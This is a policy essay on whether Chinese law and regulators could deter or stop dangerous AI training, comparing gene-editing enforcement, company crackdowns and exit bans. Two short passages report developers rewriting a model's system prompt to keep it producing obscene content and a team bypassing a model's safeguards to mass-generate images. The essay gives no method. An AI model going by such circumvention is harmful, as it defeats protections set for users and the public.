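In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued separate ethics measures for AI. According to the summary in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, organisations that create AI algorithms, models and systems must set up a review committee or use an outside one. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) says reviewers should consider human well-being, fairness, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy. Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) reports that the measures single out models that can shape opinion and systems that merge humans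 with machines. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* (2026) notes that the ministry began a pilot programme on 9 May.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes self-review by institutions as the core of the system. Self-review is the part that failed in medicine, since nobody outside the hospital checked He Jiankui's ethics form. An AI company's committee includes employees of the company, which has just spent heavily on the project under review. The outside experts are a better safeguard, but they only see models that are on the list. The list focuses on public opinion and autonomous decisions, so it might not include a model that was mainly good at designing pathogens.

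### An edited embryo and an unreleased model

The penalties that a Chinese legal document can create depend on who issued it. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, only the national legislature can create penalties that take away someone's freedom, and crimes must also be defined by statute. Ministries can create fines on their own authority only up to a limit, which the State Council has generally set at 100,000 yuan. Notices and guidelines cannot create penalties.

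| Issued by | What it can impose | In medicine | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National legislature | Prison, and all lesser penalties | Crime of implanting edited embryos | No crime of training a forbidden model |
| State Council | Large fines, closure, long bans | Order No. 818 | No regulation limiting training |
| Ministries, in formal rules | Warnings, public criticism, small fines | Assisted reproduction rules of 2001 | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
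| Ministries and standards bodies, in notices and guidance | Nothing of their own | Embryo research guidelines of 2003 | Ethics measures, agent guidelines, safety frameworks |

Suppose a top-grade hospital implants an edited embryo in a patient and charges the couple 2 million yuan. If a court finds the circumstances serious, the people who did it have committed the 2021 crime and face up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the circumstances are especially serious. The hospital has also carried out research that Order No. 818 forbids. Because it made more than 1 million yuan, it is fined 10 to 20 times its gains, or 20 to 40 million yuan. It also forfeits the 2 million, is barred from such research for five years and can lose its licence. The doctors lose their licences, and the managers and staff responsible face bans of ten years to life.

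The hospital has the first duty to report. It must stop a study and inform the health authorities within five working days if the study causes serious harm or a public outcry. A hospital that is deliberately breaking the law is unlikely to report itself. If the sponsor is a university, the department that supervises the university must pass on any violation it discovers. Order No. 818 doesn't require nurses or embryologists to report violations, but it promises a reward and confidentiality to people who do.

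No such limit exists today, but if Beijing capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations and a company in Hangzhou used twice that on a model only its own engineers would ever use, the consequences would depend on what kind of document set the cap. A cap in a safety framework would be advice. Breaking a cap in a ministry's rule would normally bring a fine of no more than 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. At a typical rent of $2 an hour per chip, a cluster of 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, so the fine would pay for about 22 minutes of training. Even a fine of 10 million yuan, the most that Order No. 818 allows when the offender has made little or no money, would pay for only a day and a half.

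The generative AI measures would not apply, since the company offers nothing to the public, and it would not have to make a release filing. It might have broken the ethics measures if it skipped the review, but if its own committee had approved the model, there might be no violation. Punishment under the ethics measures comes from other laws, chiefly the law on scientific and technological progress. That law lets officials order a correction, take back public research money and, in serious cases, bar the offender from publicly funded projects for a time.

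Hardly anyone would have to report the training run. For work on the special list, the company must register the approved project on a national platform within 30 days. Otherwise, the staff, the chip supplier and the power company have no particular duty to report it. China's rules on reporting AI and cybersecurity incidents apply when something has gone wrong, so they would not cover a large training run that finishes on schedule.

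Prosecutors could look for a related offence, as they did with He Jiankui. But China does not license AI engineers as it does doctors, so there is no AI equivalent of practising medicine without a licence. If the model had broken into other people's computers, prosecutors could use the laws against hacking. Otherwise the likeliest charge is "illegal business operations", a notoriously broad offence. In 2016 a court in Inner Mongolia convicted a farmer, Wang Lijun, of it for buying and selling corn without a permit, though he was acquitted in 2017 after the Supreme People's Court ordered a retrial. The offence also requires a breach of a national law or a State Council rule, so defying a ministry's limit would not be enough by itself. Even if the State Council set the limit, a model that nobody can buy or use would be hard to treat as a business operation.

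## Whether punishing individuals stops others

A state may not need to catch every offender if a few harsh punishments deter everyone else. It would then matter less that inspectors overlook small teams or that prosecutors would struggle to find a charge for training a dangerous model. In medicine, the obvious test is He Jiankui's prison sentence. In AI, Chinese courts have begun to jail developers, though for pornography offences, and officials now decide whether some of the country's best engineers may travel abroad.

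### He Jiankui after prison

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022, according to Fortune (2023). Around the time of his conviction, Xinhua reported that the authorities had banned him for life from working in assisted reproduction and from applying for publicly funded research projects. He said he applied anyway. The Star's *He Jiankui, creator of world's first gene-edited babies, seeks Chinese government funding* (2022) reports that he had moved to Beijing and wanted government money for a DNA synthesiser. That November he posted photographs from what he called the first day of the Jiankui He Lab. A few months later he told the South China Morning Post, "I did it too quickly". He said his team would monitor the three children for life and set up a charity for their medical costs, because no private insurer would cover them.

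In February 2023 he announced that he had a Hong Kong visa for talented workers. The Standard's *Jailed Chinese scientist who edited babies genes granted Hong Kong talent scheme visa* says he planned to study gene therapies for rare diseases there and had contacted local academics and companies. Hong Kong cancelled the visa within hours and began investigating whether he had lied to get it. The application form had not asked about criminal convictions, and officials then added the question.

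His activities since then are less clear. When NPR visited him in June 2023, he was working in a mostly empty shared office on the edge of Beijing, according to Michigan Public's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023). The following year he told a Japanese newspaper that he had resumed research on editing human embryos and was following international rules, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Challenging bioethical taboos* (2024). Laboratory work alone would not break the 2021 law. But a later interview carried by the Center for Genetics and Society says he has no laboratory or academic affiliation and that, by his own account, the government has confiscated his passport. *Genes, power and controversy*, a New York Times profile reprinted by The Star, reports that he is back at work and sees more of an opening for researchers who push boundaries.

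In 2026 He Jiankui was still giving his views freely from Beijing. BCI Intel's *What is He Jiankui planning with his new brain-computer interface venture?* reports that he is setting up a laboratory for devices that connect the brain to a computer. No established news organisation appears to have confirmed this. He has announced laboratories before, and it isn't clear what any of them has produced, so this venture may not amount to much.

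Prison plainly didn't persuade He Jiankui that he was wrong. The Center for Genetics and Society's interview describes him as presenting himself as a martyr for the technology. The need for a fertility clinic has held him back, because he can't repeat his work without one and no clinic could openly take him on. A programmer who came out of prison with the same views would need only a laptop and a rented server. Bans on working in a field are therefore likely to restrain a scientist like him much better than they would members of a small AI team.

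### Eight years without another known case

No further birth of a gene-edited baby has come to light in China or any other country since the third child was born in China in 2019. Because this is also true of countries that have never jailed anyone for it, the lack of births in China doesn't show that the prison sentence and the new crime deterred others. Most scientists may have stayed away because the technique is still unsafe and their colleagues would despise them for using it.

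Chinese hospitals can also keep a secret for a long time. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Jane Qiu, 2026) describes the case of Mei, a Shanghai girl with a mild developmental disorder, whose parents paid the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong and his team $860,000 to develop a gene therapy for her. In March 2025, when she was six, the team injected trillions of viral particles carrying gene editors into her spinal cord, and she died within days. The consent form had not mentioned the risk of death. A year later the team published its preclinical results in *Nature* without disclosing her death, and Chinese media hailed her case as "a world-class breakthrough".

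The treatment differed from He Jiankui's crime in that it targeted a child's brain rather than an embryo, and a leading hospital had approved it. But the case does show what other researchers could learn about the risk of punishment. The local health authority already knew something was wrong, because the hospital paid it a modest fine after the death, according to an investigation by Science and Retraction Watch quoted in CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). Qiu Zilong faced no public sanction then. The investigation appeared in July 2026, and he lost his job in November, after a separate inquiry by the Shanghai government. The Straits Times reports that this inquiry also faulted the scientists for failing to flag warning signs from a safety study in monkeys.

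A researcher could reasonably conclude that the penalty is small if the matter stays between the hospital and local officials, but large if journalists find out. That gives researchers a reason to avoid publicity, but not necessarily to follow the rules. Jane Qiu found other signs that people avoid disclosure. A death in a gene-editing trial led by the company HuidaGene remained undisclosed for about 15 months, and several researchers told her that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to report harm to patients.

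If a hospital can keep a child's death out of the news for over a year, a clinic could probably hide a healthy baby for longer, especially as the parents would want privacy too. A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that without the threat of prison we would expect an average of two more edited births in China over these eight years, and that each would have a 30% chance of becoming public. The expected number of known births is then 0.6, and if they occur independently:

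P(no known birth, without deterrence) = e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55

If the threat of prison deterred everyone, the chance of no known birth would be 1. Starting from even odds, eight years without a known birth would raise the probability that deterrence works only to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.55), or about 65%. If every edited birth became public, the same eight years would raise it to 88%. A guess lower than two births would make the absence of known births even less informative.

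### How large a penalty has to be

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a decision like any other, in which people compare what they might gain with what they might lose. In its simplest form, a penalty deters someone when:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance of punishment, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the offence. To deter the offence, the state needs p to be greater than G ÷ F. If the gain is a quarter of the penalty, the state has to punish more than one offender in four.

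Deterrence depends on how likely the offender thinks punishment is. Drexel and Kelley say He Jiankui expected praise, and the guidelines he broke carried no penalties, so he probably thought he had almost no chance of going to prison. A longer statutory sentence would have done little to deter him. His conviction may have done more to deter others by showing them that prison was possible. This fits criminologists' general finding that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

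The model measures gains and losses in yuan and assumes that a year in prison, including lost income and reputation, is as bad for a researcher as losing 3 million yuan. He Jiankui's three-year sentence and 3 million yuan fine are then equivalent to losing 12 million yuan (about $1.8 million). A scientist who wants fame has to announce the work, and after 2019 would expect almost certain punishment. If the chance of punishment is 90%, only someone who values the fame at more than 10.8 million yuan would go ahead.

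A clinic that edits embryos secretly for money is harder to deter. At the price Mei's parents paid, about 5.8 million yuan, a researcher who kept half would gain 2.9 million. The state would have to punish about a quarter of such researchers to make the work unprofitable, and they have no reason to announce what they do. Article 336-1's maximum sentence of seven years would help only if the authorities found them.

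Companies are a different problem from individuals because the sums involved are much larger. The highest fixed fine in China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, is 10 million yuan. It applies only to the gravest consequences, such as the loss of a critical computer system's main functions, so regulators might not be able to impose it for an unreleased model.

At $2 per chip-hour, the 145-day training run on 20,000 chips described earlier would cost about $139 million, or 930 million yuan. If a forbidden model raised the value of a company of DeepSeek's size (about $44 billion) by just 1%, the company would gain about 2.95 billion yuan, or roughly 2.02 billion after paying for the chips. The fine is about 0.5% of that net gain, so it would have to be some 200 times larger to deter the company, even if punishment were certain.

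A state can deter others more effectively by taking away the gain. If officials made the company delete the model, the company would lose the 2.95 billion yuan of added value as well as paying the fine.

China can also punish the people involved. An engineer who expects a bonus of 2 million yuan for the project has far less to gain than the company, and the company can't serve the engineer's prison sentence. The table compares these cases.

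| Offender and penalty | Gain (million yuan) | Penalty (million yuan) | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher editing embryos secretly: three years and a fine | 2.9 | 12 | 24% |
| Company: highest cybersecurity fine | 2,020 | 10 | No chance is high enough |
| Company: the fine and deletion of the model | 2,020 | 2,960 | 68% |
| Engineer at that company: three years in prison | 2 | 9 | 22% |

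The gains and the monetary value of a year in prison are guesses, but better guesses would not close the gap between the company and its engineer. On these figures, deterring employees takes a much smaller penalty than deterring the company. A frontier project needs hundreds of employees, so it might stall if even a fraction refused.

Deterring AI engineers by punishing individuals is difficult because an engineer currently risks prison only if prosecutors can find a related offence. Engineers also have to believe that the state would jail them for work their employer had ordered, and those at a favoured firm may well assume that someone in the government has approved the project.

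Becker's model also leaves out people who aren't weighing gains against losses in this way. He Jiankui seems to have thought that people would eventually decide he had been right. An engineer who believes that everyone should be free to use and modify AI models might publish one despite knowing they would go to prison.

### Prison for small AI developers

The Chinese authorities have already jailed people for what they did with AI models. The best-known case concerns Alien Chat, an app that offered young people an AI companion for intimacy and emotional support. On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai court upheld prison terms for two of the people behind it, one of four years and the other of 18 months. The longer term is a year more than He Jiankui's.

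The trial court found that the developers, who had not trained a model themselves, had connected the app to a foreign one. They had also rewritten that model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so that it would keep producing obscene content, the court found. 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) gives the figures from the judgment. The app launched in June 2023 and attracted about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. All but nine of the 150 users had at least one obscene chat in the sample.

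Police arrested the two in April 2024 after a user reported the app, according to *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). The app had been running for about ten months by then. As with He Jiankui, the authorities learned of the work from someone outside the government after it had begun to have the effects they objected to.

They also had trouble deciding what the crime was. 刘 describes how the police investigated one defendant for illegal use of an information network but detained him for making obscene material for profit. Prosecutors eventually charged him with distributing it. The trial court convicted both defendants of making it, and the appeal court changed this to making and distributing it but left the sentences the same.

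It is hard to say who "makes" a text that a model writes at a user's request, so officials probably hadn't just decided to punish the developers and then looked for a label. The appeal judges adjourned the first hearing in January 2026, partly to consider whether they needed experts to explain the technology. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reported the adjournment. But the uncertainty didn't protect the developers, who had been in trouble with the police since 2024.

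In this case prosecutors could charge a programmer because selling obscene material was a crime long before chatbots existed and the users' chats supplied the evidence. With an unreleased model, they would probably have neither an existing law to charge under nor users' chats to use as evidence. The case is good evidence that the state will act against a small AI developer, but much weaker evidence that the law would apply to the work that worries AI safety researchers.

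A second case, which began three months after the Alien Chat arrests, suggests that those arrests did not deter everyone. 新浪财经's *程序员开发AI色情软件获刑* (2026) reports that Zheng, a former programmer at a game company, came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and recruited five people to build one like it. Their service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025, and a court later sentenced all six to between 37 and 46 months in prison, plus fines. According to *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, they bypassed a model's safeguards and generated hundreds of thousands of images before a court in Zhejiang convicted them.

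Zheng may never have heard of the Alien Chat case. It set off a public debate only after Beijing News wrote about it in January 2026, so it can't have deterred many people before then. The next few years should be a better test, because programmers now have two widely reported cases to consider. At the valuation used above, four years in prison is equivalent to losing 12 million yuan, while Alien Chat took in 3.63 million before expenses. Someone copying it would expect to lose more than they gained if the chance of prison were above 30%.

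The large companies' experience with companion apps was different. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a rule of July 2026 forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw theirs. As far as is publicly known, none of their staff went to prison. Their apps may have been lawful until the rule arrived, so this isn't necessarily favouritism. Still, the difference makes the prosecutions weak evidence of how the state would treat an engineer at Alibaba.

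### Control over where AI engineers go

Officials can also pressure individuals without convicting them. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed government approval to travel abroad. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) adds that the restrictions apply to founders, researchers and executives, although outsiders don't know exactly how officials choose them. China has long held the passports of some academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies. Extending such control to private AI companies is new, though DeepSeek's parent company was already keeping some employees' passports in early 2025, according to The Information.

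The restrictions have since spread to families. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for a short holiday. Officials expect to add more names to the list.

New regulations give some of this a firmer legal basis. Since 15 September 2026 the authorities have been able to ban anyone they think endangers the country's "industrial or technological security" from leaving China. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they can do the same to people who break technology import and export rules. People who broke the law while abroad can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined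 and easily adjusted".

China's rules on outbound investment, published in June 2026 and in force since July, cover staff whom a company sends abroad. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Article 13 forbids investors to move restricted technology out of China without a licence, including indirectly, such as by relocating engineers or giving technical guidance across a border. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* says the earlier rules did not explicitly cover relocating engineers. RTHK (2026) links the change to Manus's move to Singapore.

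All these measures are meant to keep valuable knowledge in China. A commentator quoted by Asia Times thinks the investment rules mainly target engineers who know about battery electrolytes, solar cells and rare earths, whom foreign companies have been hiring to get around export controls. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* says Beijing is treating elite scientists and engineers as strategic assets. There is no sign that officials designed the controls to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

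Travel approvals could still help with the last step of enforcement, which is making sure an order is obeyed. If Beijing banned some kind of training, the obvious way around the ban would be to move the team to Singapore and rent chips there, and travel approvals would make this much harder. Officials running such a system also have to keep a list of the key people at each laboratory, which would be useful to inspectors looking for a forbidden project. The Asia Times commentator points out that exit bans let the authorities act before any harm is done, which they failed to do with He Jiankui.

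The export rules might deter individuals from publishing a model against orders. In October 2026 Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had by then registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Registration should give officials some warning before a laboratory publishes a model. If the final rules treat unregistered publication as an illegal export of technology, the engineer who uploads the files could face an exit ban. The ban would be a serious penalty for someone with a partner or an investor in another country, but would matter little to someone who never planned to leave.

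The main weakness of these controls as a safety measure is that they restrict where people go, not what they build. An engineer can train a forbidden model in Hangzhou for years without leaving the country, and officials would have no reason to object under these controls as long as the knowledge stayed in China. The controls may even make forbidden work harder to stop from inside a laboratory, because an employee who objects can't easily take a job abroad or speak to foreign researchers about it in person.

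They may also drive some people away. Bloomberg's reporters think ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving, according to InternetUA. Those who left would be beyond Beijing's reach, whatever they built. Damien Ma of the research centre Carnegie China, quoted by Nusca, thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

Small teams would mostly escape exit bans. Officials list people because those people are valuable to a strategic company, and three little-known engineers who strip the safeguards from a published model would not be. If they had already put the result online, a ban would also come too late.

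## Whether the state would act against firms it favours

The AI developers China has jailed so far ran small pornographic services and had no backers in government. Stopping Alibaba or DeepSeek would be different, because the state has helped to build them up. He Jiankui's case has some bearing on companies like these because he too had official support, though most accounts describe him as an outsider. Beijing has also acted against organisations much closer to it than he was.

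### How much of an outsider He Jiankui was

He Jiankui returned to China from a research post at Stanford in 2012 under the Peacock Plan, Shenzhen's programme for recruiting scientists from abroad, reportedly with 1 million yuan in start-up funding. He later joined the Thousand Talents Plan, the national equivalent. His DNA sequencing company, Direct Genomics, announced in April 2018 that it had raised 218 million yuan, around the time of the embryo transfer that led to the twins. He was also a candidate for a national prize for young scientists until the week he announced the births, when the China Association for Science and Technology, which runs the prize, removed him from the list.

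It is less clear whether public money paid for the embryo project itself. In February 2019, the health news site STAT reported that the trial's registry entry, a consent form and a set of slides together named the science ministry, Shenzhen's science commission and the university as public funders. The Shenzhen commission had already denied funding the project, and the provincial investigators concluded that He Jiankui raised the money himself.

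Both accounts are open to doubt. The scientist, whose team fabricated an ethics certificate, might also have falsely listed official funders to look respectable, and the officials who denied paying had an obvious interest in doing so. General grants to his laboratory may also have covered some of the costs without anyone in government approving the experiment. The state certainly supported the scientist, but there is no good evidence that it knowingly paid for the gene-edited babies.

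J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University who interviewed He Jiankui at length, argued in a 2021 essay for MIT Technology Review that "rogue" is the wrong word for him because he was following leading scientists. By 2017, many of them had moved from asking whether anyone should edit embryos to asking under what conditions. That February, the US National Academies said in a report that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict limits. A month earlier, at a meeting in Berkeley, He Jiankui heard a senior American scientist say that "cowboy science" often drives breakthroughs. On this view, he was trying to win a race that his field and his country had both set up, and people called him a rogue only after the result caused a scandal.

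About 60 people knew and kept quiet, which fits Hurlbut's account, as does the praise that the People's Daily website published and then deleted. But the substituted blood tests count against it, because a scientist who believed he had permission would have had little reason to deceive the fertility doctors. Hurlbut seems right about the ambition and the encouragement, but these don't amount to authorisation.

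He Jiankui's place in two talent programmes did not protect him for even a week once the news was out, but this only slightly changes what we can learn from his case about AI. The Thousand Talents Plan had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2018, so the state could easily spare one of them. A celebrated engineer at DeepSeek would probably be no safer. DeepSeek itself is much harder to replace, so the case is weaker evidence that the state would act against the company.

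### A quiet penalty for BGI and Huashan Hospital

BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen, was much more valuable to the state than He Jiankui. It is one of the world's largest DNA sequencing organisations, and the government chose it to run the China National GeneBank.

In September 2015 the science ministry penalised a BGI subsidiary and Huashan Hospital, a leading teaching hospital in Shanghai. They had worked with Oxford University on the genetics of depression in Chinese women without the approval that Chinese rules required for foreign collaborations. BGI had also sent some of the genetic data abroad over the internet. The ministry ordered both institutions to stop the research and destroy any samples and data still in China. It also suspended their international work on Chinese genetic material until they passed an inspection.

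Neither institution paid a fine, and the ministry announced no punishment for any individual. It didn't publish the decisions until October 2018, three years later and a month before He Jiankui's announcement. In the meantime, the GeneBank opened under BGI's management in 2016, and BGI's main medical subsidiary listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange in 2017.

The order also came too late to prevent much, because the researchers had published their main results, from more than 10,000 women, in *Nature* about eight weeks earlier.

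BGI's treatment was lenient partly because the 1998 rules gave the ministry few penalties to choose from. The State Council replaced them in 2019 with a regulation that allows fines of millions of yuan. An unapproved research collaboration on depression is also much less serious than altering a child's genes. So favouritism alone does not explain the difference between BGI's treatment and He Jiankui's three years in prison.

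A quiet order like this could still be enough to control an AI developer if it made the laboratory delete a forbidden model, though outsiders might not hear about it for three years, if ever.

### Ant Group and Didi

Two actions against technology companies are better known because the companies had just sold shares to investors around the world or were about to.

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant was funding about 2%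 of the credit it arranged. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing a change in the regulatory environment.

So the authorities did not need to show that Ant had broken a law. They justified acting against it by changing the rules, or by announcing that they would. Where China's AI law lacks an offence, the gap is a serious obstacle for a prosecutor who wants to jail an engineer, but a much smaller one for a regulator who wants to stop a company.

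Ant was also a company the government might have been expected to spare, because the national social security fund owned shares in it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally decided to halt the listing, and later that officials were uneasy about some of the investors who stood to profit, including people with ties to political families. Ant's valuation fell from about $313 billion at the listing price to about $79 billion when it bought back shares in 2023. That year regulators ordered Ant and its subsidiaries to pay 7.12 billion yuan in fines and confiscated gains.

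Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a cybersecurity review, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange in June 2022. On 21 July the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for illegally collecting and using personal data. The CAC also fined Didi's chairman and its president 1 million yuan each, a third of He Jiankui's fine, and neither went to prison. The app returned to the stores in January 2023.

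Didi's fine was large enough to deter a company, unlike the fixed fines that might apply to a forbidden training run. It was about 800 times the maximum in the Cybersecurity Law, and about four times what a company of DeepSeek's size stood to gain in the earlier example. The CAC could fine Didi that much because China's personal data law allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual revenue. AI companies handle a great deal of personal data, so a regulator who wanted to stop one for another reason could look for a data violation, much as He Jiankui's prosecutors settled on a charge of practising medicine without a licence.

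Both cases count against the simplest form of Zhang's argument, that the state is slow to act against companies whose success it needs. In each case the state acted within days, without a public scandal forcing it to. The cases fit her full argument better, because it makes an exception for threats to stability. Chinese leaders have long seen runaway lending as such a threat, and they came to see the travel records of hundreds of millions of people similarly.

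Neither case, however, required the state to discover anything, because Ant had published a prospectus and Didi's shares were trading in New York. A laboratory training a forbidden model would not announce it publicly, so the state would have to detect it.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

The closest case to frontier AI is the start-up Manus. Its sale to Meta and the reversal of that sale took a little over eight months:

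- **Summer 2025.** Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It recast Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).
- **29 December 2025.** Meta acquired Manus for about $2 billion. The Chinese authorities began investigating shortly after the announcement, while Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", as ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) recounts.
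- **March 2026.** The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders, the chief executive Xiao Hong and the chief scientist Ji Yichao, from leaving China during the review.
- **April 2026.** The NDRC ordered the companies to undo the deal.
- **June 2026.** Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems and told its own employees to stop starting projects on the platform. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.
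- **11 August 2026.** Manus told its users that it would again be "operating as an independent company", in the words quoted by Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026). It also said it would delete some of the data that users had generated since the sale.
- **3 September 2026.** Manus was running independently under its original founding team, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported.

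A Chinese agency made an American company give up Manus, a business based in Singapore. The state newspaper China Daily called this "a rare unwinding" of a prominent cross-border technology deal in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Such reversals are rare because a buyer normally can't return a software company intact once the two have begun to merge.

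Beijing had leverage over both sides of the deal. The founders were Chinese citizens, and if the travel ban was as reported, they could not wait out the dispute in Singapore. Meta's services are blocked in China, but it earned more than $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based there, mostly companies selling to customers abroad. That is about nine times what it paid for Manus. A foreign buyer with no Chinese revenue might have resisted for longer, so Beijing probably has less power over companies that have left the country than this case suggests.

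The order also couldn't erase what engineers had learned during the five months Meta's staff worked with Manus before the data systems were separated.

Manus is still the best evidence that Beijing can enforce an order. The state acted across two borders against people in the AI industry whom it had reason to value, and by September it had what it demanded. The founders seem to have kept their company and avoided prosecution. They were treated far more gently than He Jiankui, although they had also done nothing that Chinese law clearly made a crime.

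### What each action was for

A further investigation of AI companies began in September 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had published a report accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic said the laboratories had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the results. Stan (2026), citing The Information, reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the CAC summoned all seven and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about user data that may have reached Anthropic.

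| Target | Stated reason | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGI and Huashan Hospital (2015) | Unapproved foreign research and, for BGI, genetic data sent abroad | About 8 weeks after the results were published | Research stopped, remaining data destroyed, no fine |
| Ant Group (2020) | Change in financial regulation | 10 days after Ma's speech, 2 days before the listing | Listing halted, company restructured, 7.12 billion yuan in 2023 |
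| Didi (2021–22) | Personal data and national security | Review 2 days after the listing, fine nearly 13 months after it | 8.026 billion yuan, 18 months out of the app stores |
| Manus (2026) | National security | Order about 4 months after the sale | Sale reversed |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot (2026) | User data that may have gone abroad | Known 12 days after Anthropic's report | No penalty as of 22 September 2026 |

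The state took these actions because of concerns about finance, data and the loss of technology to foreigners. In other cases, such as the removal of ByteDance's news app in 2018, it acted because of content. It took none of these actions because a technology might cause a catastrophe, and no agency told any of these companies to make a product less capable. As Manus separated from Meta, it promised its users features that would "push the boundaries of what's possible for general AI agents", and nothing in the order prevented it from building them.

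The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, the original report, says the CAC's investigation followed Anthropic's allegation that the two companies had routed sensitive user data to Claude. That allegation is enough to explain the investigation. Stated reasons can be misleading, though, and the CAC could in principle be using the investigation to get a closer look at the companies' models. When the Shanghai exchange stopped Ant's listing, it cited regulatory change, but few observers thought Ma's speech was unrelated.

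Alibaba was not the focus of the investigation, although it accounted for more than 151 million, or 79%, of the roughly 190 million exchanges Anthropic counted. Moonshot had about 23 million and DeepSeek just over 12 million. A cynical reading is that regulators went after the smaller companies and left Alibaba alone. The reporters' explanation is that Anthropic's most detailed examples involved DeepSeek and Moonshot, and regulators may well have started with the cases that already had detailed evidence. The cynical reading will be more plausible if the CAC eventually punishes the two start-ups and takes no action against Alibaba.

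As in the He Jiankui case, the authorities appear to have learned of the problem from a foreigner's publication. Anthropic could see the traffic because it arrived at Anthropic's servers. The CAC oversees these companies and can enter their offices, but it had apparently not noticed that they were sending millions of customer requests to an American rival.

As in medicine, nobody has a list of the cases that officials left alone. Even so, the 5% chance of punishment assumed for favoured firms in the earlier example looks much too low for finance and data, where Beijing has repeatedly acted against its biggest companies. That figure could still be right for safety.

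### Why Beijing might hold back from AI companies

The most obvious reason for the state to hold back is that it has invested directly in AI. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. But the state is a minor investor in cash terms, since the fund equals only about 6% of what Rhodium Group expects 13 listed companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone.

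The state has put much more into the conditions AI companies depend on than into the companies themselves. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes a policy with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans power stations and data centres together, guarantees demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and tax breaks, and directs university places and money towards training the engineers the industry needs. Provincial and city governments compete to attract the companies. This gives officials at every level a reason to want the companies' work to continue.

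Companies also help to write their own rules. In July 2023 the government chose Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and three others to develop national standards for large language models under Shanghai AI Laboratory, as MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* reports. This arrangement can produce better standards because the companies have the expertise, but it is less likely to produce a limit that would stop one of them from training its next model.

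A state stake in a company can, however, make the company easier to control. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. A director appointed by the state can ask what a laboratory is training, which an inspector can't learn from a data centre's electricity use. State ownership may therefore make the state better able to detect violations but less likely to act on them.

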